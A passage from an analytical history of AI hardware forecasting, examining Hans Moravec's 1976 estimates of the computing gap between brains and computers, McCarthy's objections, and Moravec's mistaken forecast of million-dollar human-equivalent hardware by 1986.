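| Human memory (bits) | 10^10 to 10^15, probably near the low end | 2.8 × 10^20 | about 2 × 10^9, for statements only | Von Neumann kept every nerve impulse for life; Good's figure leaves out everything except what a person learns as statements |
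| Machine required | at most about 10^9 bits of storage | no estimate | 10^9 to 10^13 components | Turing's machine had to pass for a person in conversation; Good's had to surpass everyone, and his higher figure allows for careless design |

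## Moravec's 1976 measurement of the gap between computers and brains

Von Neumann and Good had compared nerve cells with computer parts, but Hans Moravec wanted to compare a whole nervous system with a whole computer running a program. He was trying to make a robot vehicle steer by television camera and had come to think the computer was far too slow for the job. In his essay on raw power, dated 12 May 1976, he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million. He reached this figure in two ways, by comparing a program's speed with that of the human visual system and by devising a general measure of computing.

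### The estimate from vision

Biologists had studied the first layers of nerve cells behind the eye in some detail. These cells compare each part of an image with the parts around it, which picks out edges, curves and movement. Moravec assumed that the rest of the visual system does the same kind of work, one layer after another, and estimated how much of it there is:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as a million pixels.
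- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, so he assumed a thousand operations on each image.
- The eye handles about ten images a second.

This comes to 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole million-pixel image.

For the computer, Moravec chose a typical operation that subtracts from each pixel the average of its surroundings. This removes areas of uniform brightness and makes edges stand out. With tightly written machine code, a KA-10 needed at least ten seconds to do this to a picture 256 pixels square. A million-pixel picture is about sixteen times as large, so it would take 160 seconds, if it fitted in the machine's memory.

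10,000 operations a second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

By this estimate, it would take 1.6 million KA-10s to keep up with one person's visual system. The computer's time of 160 seconds is believable, since at the KA-10's average speed of about 0.4 MIPS it allows about 60 instructions per pixel, and Moravec later estimated that detecting one edge or movement takes about 100 instructions.

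The visual system presumably applies every operation to every part of every picture, but a general-purpose computer does not have to. Moravec allowed "an order of magnitude" for this, though he reduced the total by a factor of 16, to 100,000 machines. He gave no calculation for the reduction, and McCarthy asked for a larger one in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*.

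The estimate of a thousand operations per image is harder to defend. Biologists knew what the first few layers did, and Moravec inferred the rest from the thickness of the cortex. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed many later estimates and gave less weight to those that scale up from one part of the brain. The retina differs from the rest of the brain, and neuroscientists are still unsure what the visual cortex does. If the deeper layers work differently from the first few, a thousand could be much too high or much too low.

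Moravec's experience with the robot is better evidence that speed mattered in practice. *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), a reworking of the essay, describes a program that tracked objects from one picture to the next and judged their distance from how far they shifted. Moravec had written it to compute no more than necessary, but it still took several minutes per picture. Testing a change often meant processing tens of pictures, which took hours. Some promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so testing them would have taken days or weeks. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet, which needed very little new programming.

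A computer 100 times as fast would have made these experiments possible, so they do not show that he needed one a million times as fast. By his account, the largest scientific machines already ran at about 100 times the speed of a KA-10, but they cost around $10 million, compared with half a million for a new KA-10.

### Compute power

The vision estimate covers only one ability. To compare a computer with a whole brain, Moravec needed a unit that applied to both. He reasoned that things which do a lot of computing change state in complicated and unexpected ways. A stationary rock is highly predictable, so it presumably computes very little. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, already had a formula for unpredictability, and Moravec added time to it:

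CP = Σ −pᵢ log₂(pᵢ) / tᵢ

CP is compute power, in bits per second. The sum (Σ) is over all the states the system could enter next, where pᵢ is the probability that the system enters state i and tᵢ is the time that change takes.

A device that tosses a fair coin once a second has a compute power of 1 bit per second. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the result is easier to guess and the device's compute power falls to about 0.47 bits per second. With a two-headed coin, it is zero. When all the next states are equally likely and equally quick to reach, the formula reduces to log₂(N)/t, where N is the number of next states and t is the time taken to reach one. This is the highest compute power a system with N possible next states can have. Doubling a machine's speed doubles its compute power, and the combined compute power of two machines that work independently is the sum of their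 individual values.

Without the division by time, the formula gives what Moravec called compute energy. For a computer with no disks or tapes, this amounts to Turing's storage capacity. Moravec compared compute power and compute energy to the power and energy of a battery.

### The KA-10 and the brain

Moravec took the KA-10 to execute one instruction in about a microsecond. It chose from 2^5 instructions, 2^4 accumulators (fast stores for the numbers it was working on) and 2^18 memory locations, making 2^27 possibilities:

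log₂(2^27) / 10^-6 seconds = 27 × 10^6 bits per second

This is too high, because different sequences of instructions often have the same result. A program that changes one memory location and then another usually leaves the machine in the same state as a program that changes them in the opposite order. Moravec assumed for simplicity that order never matters. A million instructions can come in 10^6! different orders (the factorial of a million), and he counted all of them as one. Dividing the number of possible states by 10^6! means subtracting its logarithm:

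27 × 10^6 − log₂(10^6!) = 27 × 10^6 − 18.5 × 10^6 = 8.5 × 10^6 bits per second

The size of this correction depends on Moravec's choice to count over one second. Over a millisecond, the same method gives a compute power of about 18.5 million bits per second, and over about six minutes it gives zero, which cannot be right. He also used a generous figure for the KA-10's speed, and at its average speed the result would be nearer 4 million. But an error of a factor of two or three matters little when the gap is a factor of a million, and Moravec rounded the figure up to 10^7 after allowing for a disk.

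For the brain, he assumed that the computing takes place in the neurons and their connections, and not in molecules inside the cells. He also assumed that evolution uses neurons efficiently, that each is either firing or not firing, and that it can change about once a millisecond. He took the human nervous system to have 40 billion of them. If every neuron can change independently, there are 2^(40 × 10^9) possible next states:

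40 × 10^9 bits / 10^-3 seconds = 40 × 10^12 bits per second

Moravec described this as about a million times the KA-10's maximum. Dividing it by 8.5 million gives a ratio of 4.7 million. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that animals with near-human intelligence have a hundred billion neurons, which would raise the ratio to nearly 12 million. His "million" is therefore a round number for a ratio between one and twelve million.

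In 1977 Moravec wrote that he had derived the factor of one million in two ways, but one result was for the visual system and the other for the whole brain. The two results agree well if vision takes up about a tenth of the brain and his discount for flexibility is right.

Few researchers had a whole KA-10 to themselves. Moravec estimated that time sharing, in which many people used the machine at once, left each user about 10^6 bits per second. High-level languages reduced this to 10^5, or to 10^4 with an interpreter, which decodes each line of a program while the program runs. He explained that compilers and interpreters turn each line into a stereotyped sequence of instructions, which makes the machine more predictable and therefore less powerful by his measure.

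| How the KA-10 is used | Bits per second | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rewired for each task | 10^12 | 40 |
| Any instruction, in any order | 27 × 10^6 | 1.5 million |
| Corrected for order | 8.5 × 10^6 | 4.7 million |
| One user, machine code | 10^6 | 40 million |
| One user, high-level language | 10^5 | 400 million |
| One user, interpreted program | 10^4 | 4 billion |

The top row comes from a qualification in Moravec's essay. He had assumed that each neuron could change independently, but had measured the KA-10 by its instructions, each of which requires thousands of parts to act together. If engineers could rewire a processor of 100,000 parts for every new task, and each part switched in 100 nanoseconds, it would reach 10^12 bits per second, and the brain would be only 40 times as powerful. He conceded that much of the million-fold difference came from the way a general-purpose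 computer works.

Moravec also rated a single logic gate of a common type at 10^8 bits per second, because it could switch every ten nanoseconds. This was about twelve times his rating for the whole KA-10. Gates lose most of this potential inside a computer, because each one's next state depends on the others. By the same measure, 400,000 separate gates would equal a brain.

His energy figures show a similar loss. Physics sets a minimum energy for producing one bit at a given temperature. By his estimates, the brain used about 10^8 times this minimum, the gate 10^10 times and the KA-10 10^18 times. He thought careful engineers could build an equivalent of the KA-10 that ran on ten watts instead of ten kilowatts, but even that machine would be ten million times less efficient than a brain.

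Moravec concluded that a million gates of the newest kind, with a trillion bits of slower storage, could probably match a human nervous system if they were connected correctly. But nobody knew how to connect them, and he did not expect anyone to work it out within a few years. He thought it would be quicker to write programs in high-level languages and run them on far more powerful general-purpose machines. The million-fold gap therefore comes largely from not knowing which circuits to build. Moravec's figures imply that better design could make up for most of the missing power, which weakens the contrast between a shortage of hardware and a shortage of ideas.

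### Whether compute power measures computing

A machine that only produces random digits is as unpredictable as a machine can be, so it gets the highest possible score. A brain whose neurons fired at random would likewise score the full 40 × 10^12 bits per second, more than any thinking brain. So high compute power is not enough for intelligence, though it may be necessary.

A computer that follows a known program from a known starting point has the opposite problem. Anyone with enough patience can predict each of its states, so strictly speaking its compute power is zero, however difficult the problem it is solving. Moravec recognized that the measure depends on what an observer knows, and wrote that the amount of computing is "in the mind of the beholder". His example was a display that counts 1, 2, 3, 4, which an adult can predict but a young child may find informative. He avoided a score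 of zero by considering every program the KA-10 could run and every way evolution could have connected the neurons. His figures therefore describe what each system could do with the best possible program or wiring, not how much useful work it does.

In a chart he added in 1977, Moravec placed the KA-10 between a slug, at about 10^6 bits per second, and a bee, at about 10^9. He placed a sperm whale above a human. He was willing to believe that large whales are highly intelligent, but without independent evidence, the whale's position is as much a problem for his measure as it was for Good's argument from the number of neurons.

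Compute power has been more useful for comparing computers. The economist William Nordhaus studied the history of computing with an adapted later version of the measure, which uses a machine's memory, the length of its words and the time it takes to add and multiply. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, liked it because these figures exist for almost every computer since 1940. But it leaves out many important operations and doesn't account for better software. For modern computers he relied on benchmarks, which time a machine on a fixed set of tasks. In an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, said that specialists generally consider measures like Moravec's inferior to benchmarks. By that standard, the vision estimate is the better of Moravec's two, since it at least starts from a task that both the eye and the computer perform.

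### What current neuroscience gives

The number of neurons is a minor problem. The usual figure today is 86 billion, from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample is compatible with an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion, and noted that a study of five female brains found an average of only 67 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the study of female brains, still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Moravec's 40 billion was probably about half the true number, and his hundred billion slightly too high.

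Moravec's estimate of how often neurons fire was much less accurate. To reach the full 1,000 bits per second, a neuron must be as likely to fire as not in every millisecond, which means firing about 500 times a second. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 firings per second. Energy is one reason for such a low rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that even 1.8 firings per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

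A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so its next state is easy to guess, and Moravec's formula gives it about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds gets about 1.5. For 86 billion neurons firing at these rates, the total is between 1.3 × 10^11 and 10^12 bits per second, or 15,000 to 115,000 times the KA-10's score of 8.5 million.

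But the computer's score is also a maximum. Moravec estimated that a program in a high-level language achieved about a tenth of the machine's maximum, and an interpreted program about a hundredth. Allowing for this as well puts the gap between about 150,000 and 11.5 million. Moravec's factor of a million falls within that range, but only because he overrated both the brain and the computer.

All these figures count only whether a neuron fires, not the computation that determines this. A typical neuron combines signals from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. A short answer can take a great deal of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an 800-bit number that took about 900 years of processor time to split into its two prime factors. He also cites an estimate by Martins and colleagues (2012) that the brain processes about 5 × 10^16 bits per second, more than a thousand times Moravec's figure. Their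 estimate counts the information that arrives at synapses, so a signal that reaches a thousand synapses counts a thousand times.

Carlsmith preferred to count floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. How many a neuron needs depends on how much of its behaviour a model has to reproduce:

| Model of how a neuron decides to fire | Operations per neuron per second |
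|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 100 |
| Izhikevich's simplified equations | 13,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed simulated neuron | 10 billion |

Neuroscientists do not agree on which model is good enough. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley equations were probably more detailed than necessary. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough for the whole brain, including synapses and learning. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software.

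If every KA-10 instruction counts as one such operation, which overstates the machine's speed, 10^15 operations a second would take about 2.5 billion KA-10s. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range would take 25 million. On this evidence Moravec's estimate of a million looks too low, and he later raised his own estimate of the brain. But Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing that would be enough, and he warned that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's, so a program that worked differently might need far less.

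## Moravec's case for solving problems by brute force, and McCarthy's objections

Closing a millionfold gap in hardware might not produce intelligence, because somebody would still have to write the programs. Moravec argued in the same 1976 essay that the programs would be fairly easy to develop once computers were fast enough. He based this mostly on the evolution of animals and the history of flight. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in a page of notes dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay's date. McCarthy supervised Moravec's dissertation, and in a reference letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1980) he called Moravec's qualifications as a researcher outstanding.

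### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Moravec pointed out that octopuses and squid developed large brains and image-forming eyes independently of the vertebrates. Vertebrates and molluscs share an ancestor something like a hydra, a simple water animal with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves, and most molluscs are shellfish that barely move. Moravec described a film in which an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and returning to its lair several times, the octopus wrapped three arms around the bowl and pulled the cork with a fourth.

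Moravec also pointed to birds. In mammals, the ability to apply a lesson from one problem to the next grows with the size of the cortex. Birds have only a small cortex, but according to experiments he cited, most birds do better at this than all mammals except the higher primates, using parts of the forebrain that mammals lack.

Moravec inferred that intelligence doesn't depend on one improbable accident. In the 1977 version of the essay, he added the general rule that nobody should expect to find in nature a device too difficult for human engineers to design. He concluded that anything that evolved can't be impossibly hard to build.

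The strongest part of Moravec's argument is that intelligence evolved in separate lineages. People can only live in a world where people evolved, so human intelligence alone is weak evidence of how easily intelligence arises. Octopuses are not human ancestors, so their cleverness does count as evidence, but only for abilities such as opening bowls. Moravec acknowledged that only one species had developed a technological culture. His claims about birds also fit badly with his view of hardware. He wrote that near-human intelligence goes with a hundred billion neurons, yet he ranked some birds with the highest mammals even though flight limits their size. If a crow can be that intelligent with a small brain, the way its neurons are connected must matter a great deal.

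McCarthy also attacked a related passage, in which Moravec had written that nerve nets must have overwhelming advantages because all animals of more than a few cells have them. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy called this fallacious, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He allowed that Moravec might only have been comparing nerves with hormones, a comparison Moravec's essay does make just beforehand. But McCarthy's principle also matters for machines. If engineers can use designs that evolution could never have reached, a machine may need much less hardware than a brain. Intelligence would then be easier to build, as Moravec hoped, but his factor of a million would be less convincing as a minimum.

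Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, used the evolutionary record to predict when machines would become truly smart. He estimated that about 300 million years passed between the first neuron and worms, about as many between worms and "dumb vertebrates", and 300 million more before humans. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. At thirty years per stage, truly smart machines would arrive by 2010. The parallel depends on which machines are treated as equivalent to worms and fish, and the prediction failed.

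Evolution also had far more attempts than any laboratory. In Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an online exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec put the number of "survival experiments" behind natural intelligence at no more than about 10^18. A computer running a million trials a second would need about 30,000 years to run that many. The argument therefore works only if human designers can skip most of the trials. Moravec thought they could, because people can predict the results of simple changes and because engineers had already worked through many of the same problems.

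### Engines and aerodynamics

Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Moravec thought people had lacked enough power. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the attempts of his own day at human-powered flight. With enough power, even a shingle will fly. Engineers could then learn aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes that still flew, and within a few decades their aeroplanes far surpassed birds.

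The history of flight supports Moravec less than this suggests. In December 1903 Langley's full-size aircraft, with a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, fell into the Potomac. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They did need a light engine, but they had already learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders. In August 1977 Paul MacCready's *Gossamer Condor* flew a figure-of-eight course powered by one cyclist, thanks to a very light airframe. Moravec's version of the essay dated eleven days later still used human-powered flight as an example of the effects of too little power.

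So the analogy supports learning by experiment and the claim that a machine needs some minimum power, but it doesn't show that a large surplus of power makes up for poor design.

### The "known brute force solutions"

Moravec wrote in the essay that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that existing computers were too weak to run them. Researchers therefore had to look for methods that needed less computing, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. He considered this honourable work but a slow way to get results, like trying to design the best possible aeroplane from first principles.

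He did not list the solutions, but for some problems they are easy to identify. Chess has fixed rules and a definite end, so a program can in principle try every line of play, and a theorem prover can generate possible proofs and check each one. But Max Newman had estimated that finding a perfect chess move would take thousands of millions of years. A computer a million times faster would still take thousands of years, so Moravec's increase would not have made even this solution practical.

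Nobody could state a rule for checking whether a description of a photograph of a room is correct, so a program could not find the right description by testing every possible one. For vision, "brute force" has to mean something vaguer, such as applying a very large number of simple operations to the picture and combining the results.

Moravec made a better argument for power in the same passage, one that doesn't require already knowing the solution. With faster machines, researchers could test rival schemes that had been too slow to run, and the results would often suggest improvements. They could also use compilers that need a lot of computing power to turn easily written programs into efficient ones. Existing tools such as MACSYMA, an MIT program for algebra and calculus, would become more capable and speed up work on theory, which would in turn improve the tools. Moravec expected the intermediate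 systems to be "inefficient kludges", but thought the final ones would be as clever as anything a theorist could design and would arrive sooner, because machines would have done more of the labour.

Moravec compared AI to rocketry. Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had built rockets without first looking for universal laws of rocket construction, and Moravec thought AI likewise needed a stronger experimental base.

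### What McCarthy granted and what he denied

McCarthy thought good enough programs could give existing computers human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. He also thought existing ideas might fail even with a thousand times the increase in computing power that Moravec wanted. Yet he allowed that Moravec's increase might lie on the shortest path.

These statements are consistent. If an idea is missing, more computing power can't replace it but may help people find it. McCarthy therefore came close to accepting Moravec's practical advice while rejecting his diagnosis. Moravec's later accounts leave out this near-agreement. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that McCarthy considered existing computers sufficient and thought the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

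Several of McCarthy's other notes correct details. Moravec had suggested that sperm whales and giant squid might be fighting a battle of wits, which McCarthy called "far out". Moravec had also doubted that modern man was the most intelligent individual animal, but McCarthy thought he probably was. McCarthy said he shared the essay's general optimism but called its sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

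### The slow-run test

McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures for vision against him. At a thousand operations per image and 160 seconds for each on a KA-10, processing one million-pixel picture completely would take:

1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

On the KL-10, a newer model five times as fast as the KA-10, the computation would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times as much computer time as the KA-10 would need. He argued that if Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could demonstrate it on one photograph, and everyone could wait for the answer.

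The test was even easier than McCarthy described. The camera on Moravec's robot produced pictures of only about 256 by 256 points. A thousand operations on such a picture, at ten seconds each, would have taken less than three hours, even without Moravec's sixteenfold reduction.

Nobody gave such a demonstration. Moravec had estimated the number of operations from the thickness of the visual cortex, but one cannot tell from the thickness what most of the operations are or how to combine them. McCarthy's objection therefore succeeds for vision, where the lack of a program, rather than the speed of the KA-10, kept anyone from running a brute-force solution.

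The same reasoning applies to any task that the computer can do slowly. If a machine's only fault is that it is a million times too slow, it should take about twelve days to do what a person does in a second. The test assumes that the machine has enough storage, and Moravec said in 2004 that his work on vision had shown the need for enormously more memory as well as speed. But a single picture from the robot's camera took up only about 400,000 bits, a small part of the KA-10's 9.4 million.

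Moravec seems to have kept working on the essay after McCarthy's notes, since the surviving text cites an IBM report of June 1976. He left the disputed sentence in that text, in the 1977 version and in his 1978 revision of the companion essay. His separate 1978 article on space and thinking machines doesn't repeat it. In that article he wrote that a computer also had to be "properly programmed" and that people disagreed about how long this would take. He added that many critical experiments were impossible because computers were too small and too slow.

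This is a more defensible claim, and McCarthy's test doesn't touch it. Moravec did not present it as a reply to McCarthy, so what follows is an assessment of how the two arguments bear on each other. A slow machine can demonstrate a method that somebody already has, but it is a poor instrument for finding one. Testing a single change often took Moravec tens of pictures. Using his full estimate for million-pixel pictures, the times come out as follows:

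| Task | Pictures | KA-10 | KL-10 | A million times the KA-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse one photograph | 1 | 44 hours | 9 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| Test one change to the program | 20 | 37 days | 7 days | 3 seconds |
| See for one second | 10 | 19 days | 4 days | 1.6 seconds |
| See for one minute | 600 | 3 years | 7 months | 96 seconds |

A researcher with sole use of a KA-10 could test about ten changes to a program a year. If the right program was a few hundred changes away, he would not live to find it, although he could demonstrate it over a weekend if someone gave it to him.

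### A robot that worked slowly

Moravec later built a vision system that worked, though slowly and on a much narrower problem than human sight. His dissertation, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), describes a robot cart that found its way around obstacles with a single television camera. It completed several 20-metre indoor courses, each in about five hours. After each metre, it stopped, took pictures and computed for ten to fifteen minutes. Moravec noted that this was on a lightly loaded KL-10, the machine McCarthy had proposed for his test.

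Outdoors, the delay caused errors. The sun moved while the program was computing, so shadows shifted by up to half a metre between steps. The program often tracked the shadows' sharp edges, so it miscalculated the cart's position. The cart avoided two obstacles and hit the third. Because a robot's surroundings, unlike a photograph, can change during the computation, a method that passes McCarthy's test may still fail on the road.

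But the cart came to work because of a change in how its camera moved, not because of more computing power. An earlier version judged distance from pictures taken as the cart rolled forward, and it miscalculated 10 to 20 per cent of the time, which gave a run of twenty steps only a 1 to 12 per cent chance of finishing without an error. Moravec noticed that some small lizards he kept swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He built a mechanism that slid the camera sideways in exact steps, so that the program could compare nine views from known positions. This solved most of the problem, though it gave the program more pictures to process.

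After the outdoor failure, Moravec also found that the program had not been using its prediction of the cart's position when it threw out bad matches. He added the prediction, which took hardly any extra computing, and reran the stored pictures. Almost all the positioning errors disappeared.

For his next experiments Moravec wanted a machine about five times as fast, which he thought would give him "considerable breathing room". He expected part of the gain to come from a better digitiser, the device that turned the camera's signal into numbers, because a third of the running time was spent getting good pictures out of a poor one. At least for the next stage of this research, he needed far less than a million times the power.

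Hanson later asked whether, by Moravec's logic, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He said that a lot of contributions depend on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

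## Moravec's forecast that a million dollars would buy human equivalence by 1986

Moravec estimated that human-equivalent hardware, with a million times the power of a KA-10, would have cost about a billion dollars in 1976. In his essay on raw power, he forecast that the price would fall to a million dollars by 1986. An AI laboratory would then have been able to buy the equivalent of a brain for what two KA-10s had cost new.

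### The price curve

Moravec started from the price of a transistor. He gave it as $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, by which time manufacturers were putting several on one chip. In a 1976 pocket calculator, a transistor cost about a twentieth of a cent. The price had fallen 200,000-fold in 25 years, close to the tenfold drop every five years that he described.

He expected prices to fall much faster over the next five years. When a product becomes cheap enough for a mass market, manufacturers compete on price and mass production lowers their costs. Moravec thought the price could then fall a hundredfold in five years. He said this had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening again with calculators and digital watches. Microprocessors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars, and because this market was even larger,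 he expected an even sharper fall. After those five years, he expected prices to return to the old trend.

For his starting price, he took the LSI-11, a small 16-bit processor that sold for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy enough extra memory to make a machine "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10". A million of these would cost a billion dollars, and the two price falls would do the rest:

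$1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 10 = $1,000,000

Moravec assumed that by 1986 the combined power of a million small computers would come from a smaller number of faster processors.

| Price of a million such machines | 1976 | 1981 | 1986 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the boom | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million | – |
| Old trend only | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |

So the date of 1986 depends on the boom. Without it, the same calculation gives 1991.

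Moravec's own prices only partly support a boom of this size. Transistors became 125 times cheaper in the eight years from 1957 to 1965, but the steepest five-year fall on his chart is about fiftyfold. The chart also lists small computers at $100,000 in 1962, $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974, a tenfold fall every six years. The later machines were also better, so these prices understate the progress, but they suggest that whole computers do not become cheaper as fast as their transistors do.

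Moravec was right that progress would continue, though many engineers doubted it at the time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he recalled that experienced engineers in the mid-1970s had published warnings that chips were near their limits (Moravec, 1998). The finest details on a chip were then about 3 micrometres across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, improved their insulators and lowered the voltages, and progress sped up.

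### What a million dollars bought in 1986

A million KA-10s would provide a million MIPS at the speed Moravec assumed, or 400,000 MIPS at the machine's real average speed. For the forecast to come true, a million dollars had to buy at least that much computing power in 1986.

The Sun-3 was a typical workstation of the mid-1980s. Moravec later described it as costing about $10,000 and providing about 1 MIPS, so a million dollars would buy a hundred of them, or 100 MIPS. Some models were faster. In *desktop super computers*, an online discussion from November 1986, one user measured a Sun 3/260 at 3.4 times the speed of a VAX-11/780. Even at $10,000 each, a million dollars' worth of that model would have provided only 340 MIPS.

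A million dollars would not buy a supercomputer. *Advanced Architecture Computers* (Dongarra and Duff, 1989) priced the Cray-2 at $15 million to $20 million and gave its peak speed as 1,951 million arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as an instruction, that is 100 to 130 MIPS per million dollars. Few programs came near the peak. One Cray-2 processor had a theoretical peak of 488 million operations a second, but *desktop super computers* lists it at 15 million on a linear-algebra test with untuned routines.

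The Connection Machine, built from many simple processors, came closest to what Moravec had in mind. Tech Monitor reported that its makers sold ten in the first year at "$1m-plus". Dongarra and Duff put the price of its successor at $1 million to $7 million, depending on the configuration. If the full original machine, which peaked at about 2,000 MIPS, also cost $1 million to $7 million, a million dollars bought between 300 and 2,000 MIPS.

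| | MIPS for $1 million | Times too little |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-3 workstations | 100 | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Share of a Cray-2 (peak) | 100 to 130 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Connection Machine (peak) | 300 to 2,000 | 200 to 3,500 |

The forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 200, even with the most favourable machine, price and target. The assumed boom accounts for only a factor of ten of that error. If Moravec had kept to the old trend, he would still have expected a million dollars to buy 40,000 to 100,000 MIPS in 1986.

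### Two errors in the price

One of Moravec's errors was to overestimate how fast computing would become cheaper. In his 1998 book, he wrote that computing power had doubled every two years until the end of the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. At those rates, a given sum would buy 64 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1976. Nordhaus estimated growth of close to 50 per cent a year from 1940 to 2002, which compounds to a 58-fold increase over a decade. Moravec had predicted a thousandfold improvement, about 16 times the increase implied by his later figures.

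The boom in microcomputers did come, and by these figures it sped up progress, but only to a doubling every 18 months. That is the same as tenfold growth every five years, which Moravec had taken to be the normal rate.

The larger error, at least by comparison with workstations, was in the starting price. The forecast was still wrong by a factor of 250 or more after allowing for the factor of 16. The $1,000 covered only a processor and memory, bought in bulk, with no disk or terminal. If Moravec was counting memory in 16-bit words, each machine held about 590,000 bits, a sixteenth of what a KA-10 held. The processors would also need a network to connect them. In his 1977 version of the essay, Moravec estimated that the network would cost no more than the processors, which could still have doubled the price.

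Moravec soon published figures that imply a much higher starting price. In his 1978 article on space and thinking machines, he wrote that the PDP-10 was a decade old and that machines at a similar price were now ten times as fast. Since a KA-10 had cost about half a million dollars, the same computing power would have cost about $50,000 in 1978, fifty times what he had assumed two years earlier. By these figures, computing had become only ten times cheaper in ten years, although in the same article he repeated the trend of a factor of ten every five years. According to the 1998 paper, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer in 1990.

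Comparing bare processors with finished workstations is somewhat unfair to Moravec, because someone building a brain-sized machine in 1986 could also have bought parts in bulk. The Connection Machine is a better comparison, since its makers built a large machine out of cheap processors, and it comes out best in the table. But cheap processors did not immediately provide usable computing. One participant in a discussion of the 1998 paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recalled that special-purpose supercomputers for robot vision usually took about five years to become usable. By then, general-purpose computers could provide the same power for less.

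### The revisions of 1977 and 1978

Moravec repeated the calculation in September 1977 and again in a 1978 revision of his companion essay. Both times he started from the same $1,000 machine and forecast human equivalence for a million dollars "in ten years", so the predicted date moved from 1986 to 1987 and then to 1988.

A hundredfold fall over five years means prices drop by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so the $1,000 machine of 1976 should have cost about $160 by 1978. Moravec may not have updated the figure, but if the price was still $1,000, the boom was already behind schedule.

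His 1978 article on space replaced the forecast with a more cautious one. Moravec now started from the largest scientific computers, which cost $10 million each and ran at more than 100 times the speed of a PDP-10. He calculated that 10,000 of them would match a brain, at a total cost of a hundred billion dollars, which Moravec called "an offer easily refused". This was a hundred times his earlier starting price. He also dropped the boom and assumed only the old trend, which gives a 10,000-fold fall in twenty years:

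$100,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $10,000,000

The article predicted that a $10 million computer powerful enough for human equivalence would exist by the 21st century. This was a very good forecast of prices. In 1998, Moravec reported that the most powerful experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. That is roughly $10 million per million MIPS, and a million MIPS was the power he had thought sufficient twenty years earlier.

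### A larger brain and a cheaper machine

But by 1998 he no longer thought a million MIPS was enough. He now estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. This is 250 times his 1976 estimate if the KA-10s in that estimate are counted at their real speed, or 100 times if each is counted as 1 MIPS.

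Most of the increase in Moravec's 1998 estimate came from how he scaled up his retina figure, and little came from the retina figure itself. His 1976 timing of the KA-10 works out at 640 MIPS for one simple operation on ten images a second. In his earlier figures, he multiplied the retina figure by 1,000 for the visual cortex and by another ten for the whole brain, then applied his sixteenfold discount. In 1998 he multiplied it by 100,000 and applied no discount.

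| | 1976–78 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| One retinal operation, ten times a second | 640 MIPS | 1,000 MIPS |
| Multiplied to cover the whole brain | × 10,000 | × 100,000 |
| Discount for the computer's flexibility | ÷ 16 | none |
| Whole brain | 400,000 MIPS | 100 million MIPS |

The new estimate therefore came from a different way of extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain, not from better measurements of what the brain computes. Moravec still knew much more about the retina than about the rest of the brain.

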